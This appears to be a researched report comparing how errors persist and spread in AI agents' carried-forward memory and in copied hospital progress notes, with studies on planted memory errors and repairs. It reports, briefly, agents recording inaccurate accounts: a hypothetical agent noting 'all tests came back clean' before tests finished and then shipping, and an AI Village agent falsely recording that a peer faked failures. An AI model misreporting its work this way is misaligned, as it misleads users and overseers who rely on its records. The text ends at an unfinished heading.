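# Error propagation through carried-forward memory in long-running AI agents

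## How hospital notes and AI agents carry text forward

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it take actions, such as typing commands or sending email, and shows it the results. An agent that works for weeks uses its earlier notes and summaries as a record of what is true. Doctors also rely on earlier text, because many of them start today's note on a patient from yesterday's. Such text is called carried-forward memory here, and a single statement, summary or rule within it is an entry. An error propagates when a wrong entry influences later answers, actions or entries. Researchers have studied this problem in hospital notes for about two decades, while most of the experiments on agents date from 2025 and 2026.

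Suppose that on Monday an agent starts a set of software tests and, while half of them are still running, writes "All tests came back clean" in its memory file. Its session (one continuous run of the agent) then ends, and the agent keeps only what it stored. On Tuesday, in a new session, the agent reads the line and builds a new feature on top of the code without checking the tests. On Wednesday, in a third session, it reads the same line and releases the software to customers.

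The same line could appear in a hospital note. On Monday, a junior doctor has results for two of four blood cultures and writes, "All tests came back clean." On Tuesday, she copies Monday's text into a new note and updates the temperature. On Wednesday, a colleague covering for her does the same, reads the line and stops the patient's antibiotic. The other two cultures grew bacteria on Tuesday, and since then either doctor could have opened the laboratory's report with one click.

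Both cases are invented, but real lines have stayed in notes much longer. American Medical News (2013) reported that Robert Hirschtick, a physician, visited a patient in a coma and told the family it was only the third day after surgery. The surgery had been more than a month earlier, but clinicians had copied "post-op day No. 2" from each daily note into the next for five and a half weeks.

### How an agent keeps memory

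A language model can work only with the text in its context window, which has a fixed size. On a long job, the instructions, the user's messages, the output of every command and the model's own reasoning don't all fit. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* that memory has become its own research field because the history of a project or a user outgrows any prompt, so something has to select what stays. They distinguish short-term memory, which holds what the current task needs, from long-term memory, which persists across interactions. They also separate memory inside the model's weights from memory in outside stores. Carried-forward memory is kept in outside stores, which people can open and correct.

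Such stores come in several forms. The simplest, according to *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, is a saved conversation history that the next turn or session can pick up. When the history grows too long, the program can use compaction, which replaces older material in the context window with a shorter summary. Compaction is one form of consolidation, which means rewriting raw records (unsummarised logs of what the agent observed and did) or earlier entries into a shorter text that the system keeps. The guide warns that a mistaken conclusion can survive after the material behind it has left the window.

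Other agents keep files, which the program loads when a session starts. If the material is too large to load, the agent searches a store and retrieves the entries that look relevant. Even a search that works perfectly can return a document that somebody has since replaced. Some systems extract facts from conversations and save them separately. These derived entries are inferred or summarised from something else, and the inference can go further than the source supports. In an example from AAIF, a user chooses Python for one prototype and the system records a permanent preference for Python.

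Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* described in September 2026 how its coding agent, Claude Code, uses files to carry text between sessions. Each session begins with a fresh context window, into which the program loads two kinds of text. People write the CLAUDE.md files, which contain standing instructions. Claude writes the "auto memory", a folder with an index and a separate file for each memory. The program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, and Claude opens the other files when it needs them. Old session transcripts are deleted after a set period, but memory files stay until a person or Claude edits or deletes them, so a note can outlast the transcript it came from.

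Anthropic has also changed what Claude saves. In June 2026, Anthropic listed build commands and architecture notes among the things Claude recorded for itself. By September, Claude was supposed to skip anything it could work out from the code. This looks like a good change, because a saved build command goes out of date when somebody changes the build, and Claude can read the code anyway.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does more of this work in the background. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex's memory feature was off by default as of May 2026. Once a user turns it on, Codex waits for a conversation to go idle, extracts memories from it, combines them with existing memories in a separate step, and adds the result to future sessions. OpenAI advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in documentation.

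ChatGPT also rewrites its own memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes a background process that synthesises information about a user from many chats and revises it over time. The process was meant to fix outdated memories, such as when someone asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore, flies home, and keeps getting restaurants in Singapore. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it.

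### The AI Village loop

The AI Village, a project of the charity AI Digest, shows the whole cycle. Since April 2025, a group of agents from different companies has pursued goals together there. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat. Binksmith describes the steps in *How the AI Village works*.

1. The agent receives a prompt. It contains some basic information from the organisers, the agent's entire memory, and recent events, including chat messages and the agent's own latest actions.
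2. The agent takes one action, such as a click or a message, sees the result and takes another.
3. After about 40 actions the program prompts the agent to consolidate, and the agent writes down whatever it wants to remember from its current context.
4. The program attaches this new text to the end of the existing memory and begins a new session, in which the agent sees the updated memory.

Most consolidations thus leave old entries unchanged. The agent has to rewrite the whole memory only when it exceeds a maximum length, and in AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) the organisers told the agents that this is uncommon. The organisers also refuse rewrites that are too short; one agent tried to halve its memory but hit a minimum of 7,500 characters. An error can stay in memory word for word through many sessions before a rewrite, which may drop it, keep it or make it worse.

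The raw record is kept. An agent can ask a search tool about a range of dates, and a second AI that sees the full chat transcript from that period answers. But an agent will search only if it suspects a gap in its memory, and Binksmith admits that an agent sometimes forgets it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.

In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes this as an outside observer who followed the Village's daily runs. Within a session, she writes, agents often notice when something doesn't match what they think they did, and go back to their action logs. After several summaries, only the conclusion is left, so the next session starts with "that issue has been resolved" but without the doubts that once went with it. Her account is qualitative and comes from a single project, so it shows that the problem occurs but gives little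 evidence of how often.

### The daily progress note

A progress note is a clinician's daily account of a hospital patient. It includes examination findings, new results, and an "assessment and plan" that covers the patient's problems and what the team intends to do about them. In teaching hospitals, residents (doctors in specialist training) often write the note, supervised by a senior doctor called the attending.

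Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, studied notes from an intensive care unit whose record system logs the origin of every character. They sorted the text into copied text, which the author pasted from elsewhere in the chart; templated text, which the system inserted automatically; and direct text, which the author typed or dictated. Earlier studies put the duplicated share of notes at 50% to 78%. In the notes that Grattan and colleagues checked for errors by hand, recent laboratory results always came from templates. A note can therefore show this morning's blood values next to an interpretation written three days ago.

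Copy-forward is the practice of starting a new note from the text of an earlier one. In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and students about it and distinguished pasting a passage from carrying over an entire note, including its template and formatting. The interviewees explained that a carried-over note keeps its structure, so colleagues can find things quickly, and that pasting a radiologist's report avoids mistakes in retelling it. They also admitted that they forget to update what they copied, especially on hectic days.

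### Four ways an entry goes wrong

An omission is information that an entry should contain but doesn't. Grattan and colleagues found a patient with an active order for ampicillin, an antibiotic, every four hours, whose plan never mentioned the drug. They found the omission by comparing the notes with the medication administration record, the hospital's log of drugs given. A source like that, independent of the entry being checked, is a reference standard.

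A commission is a statement that was wrong when someone wrote it. During a game in the AI Village, agents voted out another agent that had suffered a technical failure. A human administrator confirmed the next day that the failure had been real. Kozobarich reports that one of the agents later wrote in its memory that the agent they voted out had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

A stale entry is one that was correct when written but no longer is. For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) watched a resident discover that a note still showed a feeding tube the team had already removed. The resident had put the removal in the plan but had apparently also copied the previous day's text, which said the tube was still in place.

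Dropping a qualification can make a guess read as a fact or change what a statement means. For example, an agent suspects that a network timeout caused a crash, but its summary keeps only "crash caused by network timeout". Verbatim copying can also drop a qualification if the text is selected carelessly. An expert in Relias Media's *Copy-and-Paste Continues to Threaten Documentation Safety* describes a clinician who copies "history of breast cancer" out of "family history of breast cancer".

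Commissions and stale entries can be hard to tell apart in practice. Grattan and colleagues classed as a commission the words "No new imaging", which an author had copied from a note two days older although the patient had since had two X-ray studies. If the sentence was true when first written, it is a stale entry under the definition used here. Their own label for staleness, "temporal error", covers copied statements that no longer fit the patient, but their count of commissions probably includes some of these too. The difference matters for repair because a better check at the time of writing would stop a commission but not an entry that becomes false later.

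### What the comparison assumes

Hospital research can inform work on agents only if three things are true in both places.

In some hospital cases, later readers have acted on the record instead of making a fresh observation. CRICO's *Copy and Paste Risk* describes an 85-year-old woman with diabetes and nerve damage whose podiatrist put her in a special boot to take the weight off a blister. He relied on her history, into which he had copied a line about her walking regularly, but her gait was becoming unstable. In a case from Hirschtick's *Sloppy and Paste* (2012), emergency doctors read "PE" in a patient's medical history as pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. The patient then had a CT scan he did not need, as Dean's *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety* (2018) recounts. An agent at the start of a session depends on the record even more. A Village agent running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2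 wrote, "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it".

That sentence is weak evidence, since a model's description of itself need not match its behaviour. Agents also ignore their notes. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rule in its Village memory to look for its own earlier message before sending feedback, but it sent duplicate feedback anyway. It explained, in a remark quoted by AI Digest, that "rules in memory don't run themselves". How often a stored error changes what an agent does therefore needs to be measured.

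Reusing text also has to take less effort than checking it. In Lee and colleagues' interviews with surgeons and residents, one attending considered line-by-line editing of copied notes not worth the time and expected errors to compound as a result. Others in the same department did correct their notes, and individuals switched between the two habits depending on how busy the shift was, as one would expect if effort drives the behaviour. An agent's memory is already in its prompt, whereas checking it uses up actions and context window space. But checking often takes little effort. An agent can open the current version of a file in a moment, so the assumption is weaker for coding than for work that depends on past conversations or other people's replies.

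The final condition is that the record doesn't show which statements anyone checked. A physician's note may contain "normal heart sounds" because the doctor listened, or because the phrase came with a template for a normal examination. A reader can't tell which, a complaint made in Center for Health Journalism's *With electronic medical records, it’s little wheat and a lot of chaff* (2017). Agent memories have the same problem. One file can hold both an observation and an approved instruction, and AAIF warns that the observation may gain authority simply from being stored there.

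Both kinds of system keep some provenance, meaning a record of an entry's source and date. The hospital software in the intensive care study could highlight copied text. Anthropic's Claude Code adds the time of the last write to memory files that have a header. Neither feature shows whether anyone checked the statement against the patient or the code. A recent timestamp may mislead readers if the last write only changed the wording.

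### Where the two settings differ

A clinician can examine the patient again and often remembers them. One surgeon in the study by Lee and colleagues read in a note that a wound had been "closed with staples" and immediately knew this was wrong, having never used staples on skin, but was too busy to fix it. An agent starting a new session has only the text in front of it. It can inspect whatever still exists, such as a file or a website, but it needs the logs to check what happened in an earlier session. Even the logs can be misleading. Village agents once spent a day searching for a document they had made up, then treated the logs of the search as evidence that it existed.

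Hospital staff mostly copy text verbatim, while agents mostly rewrite it. Even in the Village, where old entries usually stay untouched, each entry began as the agent's own summary of its last 40 actions. Software can trace copied text by matching one note against the next, but this doesn't work for paraphrases. Each rewrite can also change an error, for example by dropping a "probably" or merging it with a neighbouring entry, so error rates from hospital notes don't directly apply to agents.

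Researchers can also rerun an agent from a saved state. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, stores checkpoints of a run so that developers can recover from a crash or return to an earlier point to find a bug, as AAIF explains. An experimenter can also use a checkpoint to remove one entry, restart from the same point and compare the results. Hospital studies cannot rerun a patient's care, so they have to infer the effect of a bad line from charts in which sicker patients also have longer stays and busier doctors. However, models vary from one run to the next, so a fair comparison takes many repetitions, and restoring a checkpoint does not undo outside actions such as sending an email.

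## Copied text in hospital records and the errors found in it

### How much text is copied

Hospital researchers can't rerun a patient's care, so most of what they know about copying comes from counting text in finished records. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022), Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia counted the words in every electronic note on adult patients that the University of Pennsylvania's health system produced from 2015 to 2020. The 104 million notes covered almost two million people and contained about 33 billion words, of which 50.1% were duplicated. The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020.

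Their program moved a window of ten consecutive words through each note, one word at a time. If the same ten words had appeared in an earlier note on the same patient, or earlier in the same note, it marked all ten as duplicated. Ten words rarely recur in the same order by chance, so most matches reflect some kind of reuse. That isn't always copying and pasting, because two doctors who use the same template also produce matching text. The method also misses anything a clinician paraphrased.

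The yearly rise may look steeper than it was, for two reasons. The collection began in January 2015, so a note from that spring had few earlier notes to match, while a note from 2020 could match five years of text. The hospitals also changed their record software around 2017. The rise is probably real, though, because Grattan and colleagues also found one in their intensive care unit, using software logs that don't depend on matching.

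Steinkamp and colleagues also traced each duplicated passage to the most recent earlier note that contained it. For 45.9% of the duplicated words, a different author had written that earlier note, so the person signing the new note was often vouching for a colleague's words.

Figures from different studies are hard to compare because they depend so much on the counting rule. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* gives the example of two sentences about a patient with abdominal pain and an inflamed gallbladder, which differ only in the position of the word "acute". They are 100% identical by shared words and 73% identical by sequence alignment. Taken alone, they would score zero with a ten-word window because each has only seven words.

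*Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review of 51 publications, found that studies defined copied text differently, and some didn't define it at all. One study counted an intensive care note as copied if at least 20% of its text matched another document, and 82% of residents' notes met that threshold. Another study, which used records from the US veterans' health system, required 40 identical words in a row and found copied text in 9% of notes. The settings also differed, so the definitions don't explain the whole gap.

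### Errors in intensive care notes

A high share of copied text would be harmless if the text were still correct, but few researchers have checked whether it is. Grattan and colleagues, who did check, first measured the make-up of 60,127 progress notes written from 2017 to 2022 in the medical intensive care unit of one academic hospital. Copied text in residents' notes rose from 42% to 56%, while the share that residents typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. A typical resident's note was about three and a half single-spaced pages per patient per day. Attendings' notes were much shorter, and their share of copied text didn't change.

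For the error check, the team randomly selected 180 notes by residents from 2022, fifteen from each month. They excluded seven because the patient had left the unit on the day of the note, which made it unclear whose errors they were. A single reviewer read the remaining 173, using software that highlighted the copied text and masked everything else. The reviewer compared the copied text with reference standards such as the medication log, signed orders and radiology reports, and recorded an error if it disagreed with a reference standard from the 24 hours before the author finished the note.

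The reviewer found 521 errors, and 149 of the 173 notes (86%) had at least one.

| Type of error | Number | Share of all errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 320 | 61% | The wound care team left recommendations, but the plan doesn't include them |
| Commission | 143 | 28% | The note has the team "holding quetiapine", but the patient is still receiving the drug |
| Temporal | 58 | 11% | The note has the team stopping a heart drug because the patient improved, but the patient got worse again and the team restarted it |

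Of the 521 errors, 450 were in the assessment and plan, the part a colleague is most likely to read for guidance. But 86 of the total concerned a safety checklist for routine care, and some of these may have mattered little. Grattan and colleagues didn't assess whether any error affected a patient.

They also used Spearman's ρ to test whether notes with more copied text had more errors. This statistic compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). For temporal errors, ρ was 0.22, which is weak because the two rankings share only about 5% of their variation (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Omissions and commissions showed no relationship with the amount of copied text, and the total number of errors showed no relationship with note length.

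This pattern makes sense because copying preserves statements that go out of date as the patient's condition changes. Temporal errors also became slightly more common the longer a patient had been in hospital (ρ = 0.15), which fits this explanation.

The study's design can't establish that copying causes three errors per note. The reviewer never checked the typed text, so there is no error rate to compare with, and typed text may contain just as many errors per line, or more. All 173 notes contained some copied text, so there was also no group without copying. In half of the notes, the copied share was between 42% and 67%, a narrow range that makes any effect of copying harder to detect.

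Omissions are the biggest difficulty in attributing these errors to copying. Copying could cause them, because a tired resident may not think to add yesterday's new antibiotic to a plan that already looks complete, but doctors who write from scratch leave things out too. The reviewer also saw only the copied text, so a drug that the resident had typed on a new line could look like an omission. Excluding omissions lowers the count from 3.0 errors per note to about 1.2.

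Other weaknesses could have made the error count too high or too low. The study used only one reviewer, so it is unclear how often a second would have disagreed. Grattan and colleagues acknowledge that an order placed just after the resident had finished writing might count as an error. They also missed some errors, because nothing in the record could confirm what a patient had complained of that day. The study still shows that wrong and outdated statements are common in copied text, at least in this unit.

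### Evidence that copying harms patients

An error in a note causes harm only if it changes what someone does. Tsou and colleagues searched for evidence of such harm and found only two studies that linked copying to clinical outcomes.

The better known study is *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, by Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013). They searched a year of records from two American health systems, covering 212,165 primary care visits, for patients who had an unexpected hospital stay or came back for more care within 14 days. Physicians reviewed these records and a control sample, and found 190 cases in which the right diagnosis could have been made at the first visit but was missed.

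In 14 of the 190 diagnostic errors (7.4%), the clinician had pasted earlier progress notes into the note for the visit. Copying mistakes contributed to five of those 14 (35.7%). Five out of 190 gives the 2.6% that Tsou and colleagues report, so the figure is a share of diagnostic errors in primary care, not of visits, patients or copied notes. Most of the 190 errors were found because the patient returned within two weeks. With only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.6% runs from roughly 1% to 6%.

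The figure also doesn't show that copying raises the risk of a missed diagnosis. The reviewers looked for contributing factors only in the 190 errors, so there is no way to know from the study whether clinicians copied less in visits without errors. Failure to review earlier documentation contributed to 15.3% of the errors, about six times as many as copying mistakes did, so ignoring the record seems to have been a bigger problem in these clinics than trusting it too much.

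Dean later misreported the 2.6% figure, attributing "more than 35%" of the same 190 errors to copying mistakes. That percentage applied only to the 14 cases with pasted notes, so Dean's figure was almost fourteen times too high. A reader who didn't open the original paper would have had no reason to doubt it.

The second study in the review concerned patients with diabetes whose doctors had advised them on diet, exercise or weight. When doctors recorded the advice in new words, each additional session per month was associated with a much higher rate of reaching the blood sugar target (a hazard ratio of 4.35). Advice recorded in a sentence copied from the previous note showed no such association. Some of those conversations may never have taken place, or the doctors who copied may also have given less thorough advice. Either explanation is more plausible than harm from the copied sentence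 itself, and either would make a copied sentence poor evidence that the doctor had counselled the patient again.

Case reports show more clearly how a copied line can lead to harm. Tsou and colleagues describe a chemotherapy patient who had previously had a blood clot in the lung. The admission note included a plan to give heparin, a drug that prevents clots, but nobody ordered it. After the patient moved to another service, doctors copied the plan for five days, presumably taking it as a record that the drug was being given. Shortly after discharge, the patient returned to hospital with another clot in the lung.

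In another of their cases, it is harder to tell how much the copying contributed. A primary care physician pasted the same assessment and plan into the notes of 12 visits over two years and failed to diagnose the patient's heart disease. The patient died of a heart attack, and the physician was found liable. The pasted text may have discouraged the physician from rethinking the problem, or the physician may have already stopped thinking about it and pasted the text as a result.

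Case reports also overrepresent serious harm. The review covered 12 copying incidents that healthcare providers had reported to a safety organisation between 2013 and 2015, none of which caused serious harm. In one, a nurse copied the details of a biopsy order and forgot to change the side, so both samples were labelled "left". Tsou and colleagues concluded that the evidence of direct risk to patients was sparse.

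### The missed spinal haematoma

PSNet's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* describes one case in enough detail to separate the effect of copying from other failures. PSNet is a patient-safety site run by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The physician Scott MacDonald wrote the accompanying commentary.

A 38-year-old man came to hospital with altered consciousness after a motorcycle crash. Over the next two weeks a haematoma (a collection of blood) grew in his neck and pressed on his spinal cord.

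| Hospital day | Doctors' progress notes | Other entries and events |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | | Doctors request MRI scans of the brain and spine |
| 5 | "Moves all extremities" | |
| 6 | Same examination text | The scans take place; the radiologist notes minimal blood or fluid around the cord in the neck, with no pressure on it |
| 7 | Same | A nurse records that he pulls his legs away from a stimulus |
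| 8 | Same | A nurse records that he does not |
| 9 | Same | A nurse records that he can't move his legs but can feel them, and adds "team aware" |
| 10 | Same | |
| 13 | | A second MRI shows a large haematoma compressing the cord; surgeons operate at once |

Six months later the man was still almost completely paralysed below the level of the injury.

The statement "moves all extremities" may well have been true on day 5, and the nurse's entry on day 7 is compatible with it, but it was false by day 9 at the latest. The software had filled in each examination from an earlier note, so the statement looked like a new finding every morning. Any doctor who relied on the progress notes would have read that the patient could move all his limbs on six consecutive days. If nobody had examined his legs on some of those days, the copied text also hid the omission, which a blank field would have shown.

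Other failures had nothing to do with copying. No progress note mentioned the radiologist's finding, so a doctor joining the case had no warning that there might be blood near the cord. MacDonald suggests that the team may have missed the finding or relied on its own reading of the scans. The nurses' notes in the same record had the correct information, but doctors often don't read them. MacDonald cites a study in which attendings and residents viewed fewer than 20% of nurses' notes.

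How much the copied sentence contributed to the delay depends largely on whether "team aware" meant that the responsible doctors knew the man couldn't move his legs. If the nurse had told them, they knew their own notes were wrong, and the delay had some other cause. If the message never arrived, or went to the wrong team, the progress notes were one of the few places they could have noticed the change, and the copied text concealed it. The published account doesn't settle this, and it leaves a gap between day 10, the last day of the identical examinations, and the scan on day 13.

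The second patient on the same page, a 56-year-old man, came to no harm. He was moving to another state and asked for a copy of his file. A physician new to the practice reviewed it first and found that it had listed a caesarean section and a hysterectomy for several years. Both operations were his wife's, and she often came to the clinic with him.

### Why clinicians keep copying

In one survey that Tsou and colleagues cite, a quarter of physicians thought that copying text in records made mistakes in patient care more likely, but 82% wanted the practice to continue.

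Interviews by Corby and colleagues help explain this. Clinicians described pressure to see more patients without extra time for paperwork, and one called the copying tools "a survival mechanism". A single note also has to satisfy doctors, insurers, regulators and possibly a court, which gives clinicians a reason to leave text in. Several interviewees called copying a "necessary evil", and some felt guilty about signing text they hadn't reviewed properly. The sample was small, with 22 volunteers from one institution. Only two were residents or fellows, although residents wrote the notes in which Grattan and colleagues found the errors.

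Some physicians also copy text because they fear losing information. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, another interview study, a member of a hospital's support team said that physicians used to several systems get nervous about entering data in just one. Others copied because filling in the separate fields took too long.

Steinkamp and colleagues put more of the blame on the design of the record. The software requires a new document for each encounter and a separate one for each author. Few clinicians have time to open the old ones, so they keep important facts in view mainly by copying them into the latest note. In their data, the average note of a telephone call contains only 42 new words, so a reader would have to open about a dozen to find 500 new words. They therefore warn that a simple ban on copying could leave information scattered across notes that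 nobody reads.

Residents' notes contained only a slightly larger share of copied text on busy days, which suggests that time pressure is not the main cause of copying. Grattan and colleagues scored each day by how many notes a resident wrote, relative to that resident's usual range. The score's correlation with the share of copied text was 0.07, which was statistically significant because there were so many notes. Busy days were more clearly linked to more templated text (0.23) and less typing (−0.21).

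This seems to conflict with the interviews, in which one doctor reported copying more when busy, but both can be right. Half of an average resident's note is already copied text, which leaves less room for an increase under pressure and suggests that copying is the normal way to start a note. Workload may instead affect how carefully residents edit the copied text, which the software's logs can't show. The score is also crude, since three unstable patients can take more time than six stable ones.

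American billing rules used to base payment partly on how many body systems a doctor had asked about and examined, which encouraged long notes. Revisions in 2021 and 2023 removed that incentive. According to MacDonald's commentary, doctors using one leading record system then spent somewhat less time on documentation, but their notes kept getting longer. Habit probably explains some of this, since many younger doctors trained when long notes were normal.

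MacDonald also points out that reviewing pasted text can take longer than documenting a new examination with the software's shortcuts. Copying therefore saves the most time for authors who skip the review.

### When language models read the chart

Hospitals have begun to use language models to summarise patients' records, so the next reader of a copied line may now be a model. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes a test of whether models pass on false statements. Researchers at Mount Sinai inserted one invented recommendation into each of a set of real discharge summaries, such as advice to "drink cold milk" for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet. Across more than a million prompts, nine widely used models frequently repeated the false advice. A planted falsehood is in one way a harsher test than a stale entry, because it was never true. But it may also be easier to catch,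 because a model with enough medical knowledge could recognise bad advice, whereas "moves all extremities" is medically unremarkable and only another entry in the chart can show that it is wrong.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) reports a less alarming result. It tested how padding and overcalled diagnoses introduced by language models affect the models that later read the text. With Gemma-4-26B as the reader, accuracy, coverage and overall quality hardly differed between the distorted version and a neutral rewording, and the uncertainty intervals for the differences all included zero. However, these scores describe whole documents. A summary can get thirty facts right and one diagnosis wrong and still score well, so a stable average doesn't rule out the kind of error that harmed the patients above.

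In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of real charts, produced inside the hospital's own record system. Most of the feedback was positive. When the physicians found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented content. But one summary changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe", where a copied note would have kept the original word. That change could push a doctor towards the wrong treatment.

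Shorter summaries could still help if most of what they drop is repetition. *DistillNote* (2025) found that summaries one-twentieth the length of the full notes kept 97% of the notes' performance in diagnosing heart failure. But this is only one diagnosis, and evidence of it usually appears in many parts of a chart. A summary could much more easily omit a spinal haematoma that appears only in one line of a radiology report and two nursing entries.

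## How long a wrong entry survives in an agent's memory

A wrong entry persists if it is still in memory at some later point, whether or not it has influenced anything. For example, a wrong phone number that the agent never dials persists without propagating. In an experiment on an agent, researchers can plant an error at a known time and follow it, whereas hospital researchers usually find an error in a finished note without knowing how long it has been there.

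A wrong entry can stay in memory without causing a wrong answer. An agent with a large store reads only the entries its search retrieves, and it may still answer correctly after reading a wrong one. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted 133 wrong values in the memory of an assistant that handles text and images. By the end of the conversations, 80% of the errors were still in memory. The search retrieved the affected records every time, but only 45% of the answers were wrong, compared with 2% after harmless edits to the same records.

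### One error in four parallel conversations

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed single errors turn by turn in *When Errors Become Memories*. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns each between a simulated user and an assistant that updates its memory after every turn. At turn 3, they replaced the assistant's answer with one of two prepared answers, which were as similar as possible except that one contained a false statement. For example, if the user had asked for morning trains, one answer would confirm morning trains and the other evening trains.

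The wrong answer can affect the rest of the conversation if the assistant saves it to memory or if the user builds her next question on it, for example by asking which evening trains have a dining car. To separate these two effects, Xiao and colleagues ran each conversation four times from the wrong answer onward.

| Run | Memory after turn 3 | Answer the user reacts to |
|---|---|---|
| N (neither path) | Correct | Correct |
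| M (memory only) | Wrong | Correct |
| Q (question only) | Correct | Wrong |
| B (both paths) | Wrong | Wrong |

After that, they let each run continue on its own. An error that entered only through the user's question could still end up in memory if the assistant repeated and saved it.

They looked for the error in four places:

- **Memory:** whether the stored text contains the error.
- **Ordinary answers:** whether the assistant's reply to the user's next question states the error or relies on it.
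- **Direct questions:** whether the assistant gives the wrong answer when the researchers ask about that fact specifically.
- **Preference:** how probable the model finds the wrong answer compared with the correct one, even if it ends up giving the correct one.

A larger model judged the first three. It didn't count a reply that mentioned the error only to correct it.

For these three measures, let N(k), M(k), Q(k) and B(k) be the share of conversations that show the error k turns after it was planted. The effects are then simple differences:

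- **Total effect** = B(k) − N(k), the effect of letting the error in through both paths.
- **Memory-path effect** = M(k) − N(k), the effect of letting it in through memory alone.
- **Question-path effect** = Q(k) − N(k), the effect of letting it in through the user's question alone.

Subtracting N(k) removes mistakes that the assistant would have made anyway. The two separate effects need not add up to the total. If the error showed up in 0% of conversations in run N, 50% in M, 30% in Q and 60% in B, the total effect would be 60 percentage points, 20 less than the sum of the separate effects (50 and 30). Xiao and colleagues mostly found either a shortfall like this or no gap. This makes sense because once one path has produced the wrong answer, the other can add little.

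### Decay in answers and in memory

With Qwen2.5-7B as the assistant, the total effect of the planted error on ordinary answers fell from 0.584 one turn after the error to 0.040 twelve turns after it. This means the error appeared in about 58 extra conversations out of every 100 at first, and in about 4 extra at the end. With OLMo3-7B, the effect fell from 0.642 to 0.067.

Part of this apparent recovery occurs because the conversation moved on. A user asking about hotels won't get an answer about evening trains, whatever the assistant has stored. Direct questions are a better test of what remains. One turn after the error, the total effect on them was 0.944 for Qwen and 0.767 for OLMo, well above the figures for ordinary answers, and it took longer to fade. Someone who reads only an agent's normal output would therefore underestimate how many errors it still holds.

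The preference measure can detect an error even when the model's reply is correct. Xiao and colleagues took the logarithm of each answer's probability, divided it by the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and subtracted the correct answer's score from the wrong answer's. One turn after the error, the result had shifted towards the wrong answer by 2.7 bits per token in Qwen and 1.6 in OLMo. Each bit doubles the odds, so the odds of the wrong wording over the correct one rose by a factor of about 6.6 per token in Qwen and 3.1 in OLMo.

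Errors affected the stored text, answers to direct questions, and preference more when they entered through the agent's memory than when they entered through the user's question. The effect of an error that entered through the user's question depended more on whether later questions returned to the subject.

The total effect on memory one turn after the error was exactly 1.0 because Xiao and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the assistant had saved the wrong answer and the correct answer had left the memory clean (125 of the 144 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo). The experiment therefore measures how long an error lasts once it is in memory, not how often a wrong answer gets there.

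The exact values also depend on which model did the judging. When Xiao and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.2, repeat all 35,280 judgements, it found fewer errors overall. But all 72 estimates of the total effect kept the same direction, and the curves over time had nearly the same shape.

A bigger problem is that the setting is very different from a working agent's. Both assistants have about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by late-2026 standards, and a 15-turn conversation fits easily into one session. The assistants also had no files to open or tests to run, so they couldn't check the error against anything outside the conversation. A stronger model with tools would probably catch more errors, but an agent that works for months also has many more chances to reuse the ones it misses.

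### Separate entries and rewritten summaries

In the main experiment, the assistant kept a single memory text and rewrote it after every turn. Xiao and colleagues also tested a store with a separate entry for each turn, from which a search retrieved the three entries that shared the most words with the current question. The effect on the stored text fell steadily in the rewritten memory but stayed high throughout in the store of separate entries.

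Each time the model rewrites a memory summary, it may correct an error or drop it for lack of room. An error in a separate entry stays until something edits or deletes that entry. Agents that mostly add to their memory, as in the AI Village, are therefore likely to keep errors for a long time.

The comparison doesn't show that rewriting is the safer design, because it covered only whether the error was still in the store, and a separate entry can do harm only when the search returns it. Xiao and colleagues also didn't count how many correct facts the rewrites lost. A memory that deletes everything after ten turns would get a perfect score for removing errors but be useless. Rewriting can also create errors that weren't in the original text.

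### Repairing the memory and the conversation

Xiao and colleagues then tested the effect of fixing the error. They planted it at turn 3 as before, made a single repair just before turn 6, and asked direct questions over the remaining turns. The table shows how much higher the share of wrong answers was, on average, than in a conversation that never contained the error.

| Repair | Remaining effect | Reduction |
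|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | |
| Conversation only | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

Repairing only the memory left almost a third of the effect. The wrong statement was still in the conversation history, where the model could read it and perhaps save it again. A user who deletes a wrong memory in the middle of a chat may therefore also need to start a new chat.

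These figures are close to a best case. Xiao and colleagues knew which statement was wrong and what the memory should have contained, so they could restore the correct version in full. In normal use, somebody has to notice the error, and may then fix one sentence but miss another that depends on it. Xiao and colleagues also tested only Qwen2.5-7B with the rewritten memory, and made the repair only three turns after the error. A later repair might achieve less, because the error would have more time to spread into other entries.

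### An invented goal in a Pokémon game

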